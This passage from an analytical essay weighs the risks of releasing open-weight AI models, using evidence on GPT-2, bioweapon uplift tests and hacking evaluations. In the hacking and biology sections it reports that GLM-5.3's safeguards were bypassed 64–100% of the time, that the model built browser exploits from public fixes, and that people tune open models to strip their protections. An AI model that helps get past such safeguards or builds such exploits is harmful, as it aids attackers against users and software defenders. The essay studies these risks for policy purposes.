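6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

A language model that writes fraudulent emails, for example, may add little risk if existing filters catch such emails regardless of who wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In October 2023, researchers at MIT had warned that open models could help people make pandemic pathogens, but had not compared the models with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues report that two follow-up studies, by RAND and OpenAI, made this comparison and found that participants with a language model were not significantly better at finding the information than those with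 only the internet.

The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues thought the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws, where defenders could use the same tools, but considerable for sexual images made without consent. People had already used open image models to produce vast numbers of such images, sometimes after tuning a model to depict a particular person. The software can run on a phone, so stopping its spread is no longer feasible.

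The low estimate for finding software flaws depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. In 2026 defenders had that advantage partly because Anthropic and OpenAI gave them restricted models first. The assumption would have been much weaker if every developer had published its best model immediately, so the estimate does not show that restraint was unnecessary.

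The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that each release changes the baseline for the next, so increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%, even though no single release looked dangerous. A group could limit the total by agreeing to measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the risk at the start of the year. A developer working alone has little reason to count the risk its competitors have already added when it assesses its own model.

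Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, cover unforeseen dangers, or get developers to coordinate. The field has also not applied it consistently. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available. A comparison on release day also misses what users add later by tuning the model.

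### What followed the releases

#### GPT-2 and the models after it

The misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not visibly occur on a large scale. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of it by the time of the full release, and no later study seems to have measured it. Such a study would have been difficult, since it is usually hard to tell which model wrote a fake review or news story. The absence of a known disaster is still informative, because enough machine-written propaganda to justify OpenAI's worst fears would probably have left some trace.

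In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a group of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society found no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. The group included Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2. They called their judgment "tentative at best" because nobody yet knew how to measure a model's overall effect. They also thought small models designed to do harm needed more attention. The sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues describe are a serious exception to any claim that open models have been harmless.

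#### Biology

Evidence about biological threats comes from tests of what models can do and includes no known attack. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained a version of its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the model in August 2025. The company gave this version web browsing and practice on tasks related to creating biological threats, but it still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Determined attackers can tune open weights themselves, as the paper points out, so this was a better test than questioning the released version.

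Newer open-weight models have fewer protections than their closed rivals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, and refused none of the risky ones. These results suggest that the reassuring studies by RAND and OpenAI are out of date, but do not show how much a beginner could achieve in a real laboratory.

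#### Hacking

The evidence has changed most for hacking. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 that same month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. In a separate test, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

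Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. The company delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was its own decision and did not achieve much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders.

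An experiment at Epoch AI shows both effects. Software makers often publish the code for a repair before users receive it, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw it reveals. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six versions of the Firefox browser came out. For every version, the model built a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the team spent over $100,000 on its Firefox research as a whole. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. The team also reported an unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, and Firefox's makers fixed it. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

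Reports of real attacks are increasing. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 attacks from 2025 in which someone reported or credibly suspected the use of AI, and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. But these figures count published reports, which may have grown partly because more people were looking. Only 119 of the 289 entries since 2023 name a model, so the totals cannot show how many attacks depended on open weights.

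Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected there would have been more attacks, but thought they would have sped up an existing trend. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and had been public for over a month without much visible change. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of serious flaws in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

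His comparison has two weaknesses. GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview, since Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that period is counted back from August, Mythos Preview did not yet exist. More importantly, defenders had spent the months between the two models using Mythos Preview to find serious flaws. The calm after GLM-5.3 came out may therefore be partly a result of Anthropic's restraint, and it is weak evidence of what would have happened in April, before anyone had started fixing those flaws.

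### A harmless release and a sound decision

A release that did no harm may still have been reckless, just as driving drunk is reckless even if the driver gets home safely. A decision can also be reasonable and turn out badly. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and his co-authors, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but his choice may still have been reasonable given what he knew in 1939.

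The same distinction applies to the students who published OpenGPT-2. As far as anyone knows, they were right that their copy would do little harm. But they published without asking why other groups had held back. Asking would have delayed them by perhaps a few weeks. OpenAI's delay looks defensible by this standard, because OpenAI was uncertain about misuse and held up research use by only a few months, though that was a real loss to the people who wanted to study the model. Deferring to OpenAI would probably not have improved the outcome in 2019, because there was apparently little harm to prevent.

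A record of releases without a disaster is also limited evidence that releasing is safe. If twenty comparable releases pass without a disaster, the true rate of disaster could still be as high as 14% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level. And the releases so far were not comparable with the ones that worry people most, since GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph, whereas GLM-5.3 can attack a current browser without help.

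### The reply on behalf of deference

Supporters of deference rely heavily on the fact that a developer can still publish weights it has withheld but can't take back weights it has released. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that people have tuned many open models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards, and that methods of preventing this remain immature.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A small hospital that lacks a good defensive model may suffer an attack that the model would have helped it prevent. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports short delays better than permanent bans, and only if defenders such as hospitals and software maintainers use the time to make repairs. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as a period for defenders to prepare, which is a sensible way to judge a delay.

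Supporters also argue against waiting for proof of harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that open models have not yet led to widespread catastrophic misuse, but denies that this shows they are safe. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major incident, which could turn the public against open models. Advocates of openness therefore also have a reason to want some caution.

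If developers begin negotiating only after such an incident, they will have to settle who votes and how to verify compliance while other models are already being developed. Shlegeris used a similar argument to persuade Leahy to support OpenAI's caution over a fairly harmless model. But people who write rules early may misjudge the danger. In 2019 people worried mostly about fake text, and a rule written for that would have done little against automated hacking. An early norm about procedure, such as asking other developers before publishing, would have stayed useful longer than a list of forbidden capabilities.

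The two sides are closer on principle than their rhetoric suggests. Bateman and colleagues, who included supporters of open release, thought some future models would justify extra caution, such as staged release. The essay defending unilateral action makes an exception for weapons technology. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which models are dangerous enough to justify restraint, and whether a group could be trusted to identify them. Better evidence could change people's minds.

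| Point in dispute | Would favour leaving developers free | Would favour deference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases | They are very rare and people can contain the damage | They are fairly common, or the worst could be catastrophic |
| Attacks using open models | The attackers could have done the same with other tools | Hosted services would have refused or caught the attackers |
| Effect on software security | Open models help defenders repair flaws faster than attackers use them | Attackers exploit flaws before users receive repairs |
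| Biological weapons | Beginners using an open model do no better than with the internet | Beginners make clear progress that they could not make otherwise |
| Use of a delay | Defenders do little with the extra time | Defenders fix their most important systems |
| Behaviour of the group | Members block competitors' harmless models | Members approve most good releases quickly |

Some of this evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Investigators could state which model an attacker used and whether it ran on a monitored service. Researchers could repeat the early biology trials with current open models after removing the models' safeguards. Evidence about how a group of developers would behave is harder to get, because no such group has yet voted on a release.
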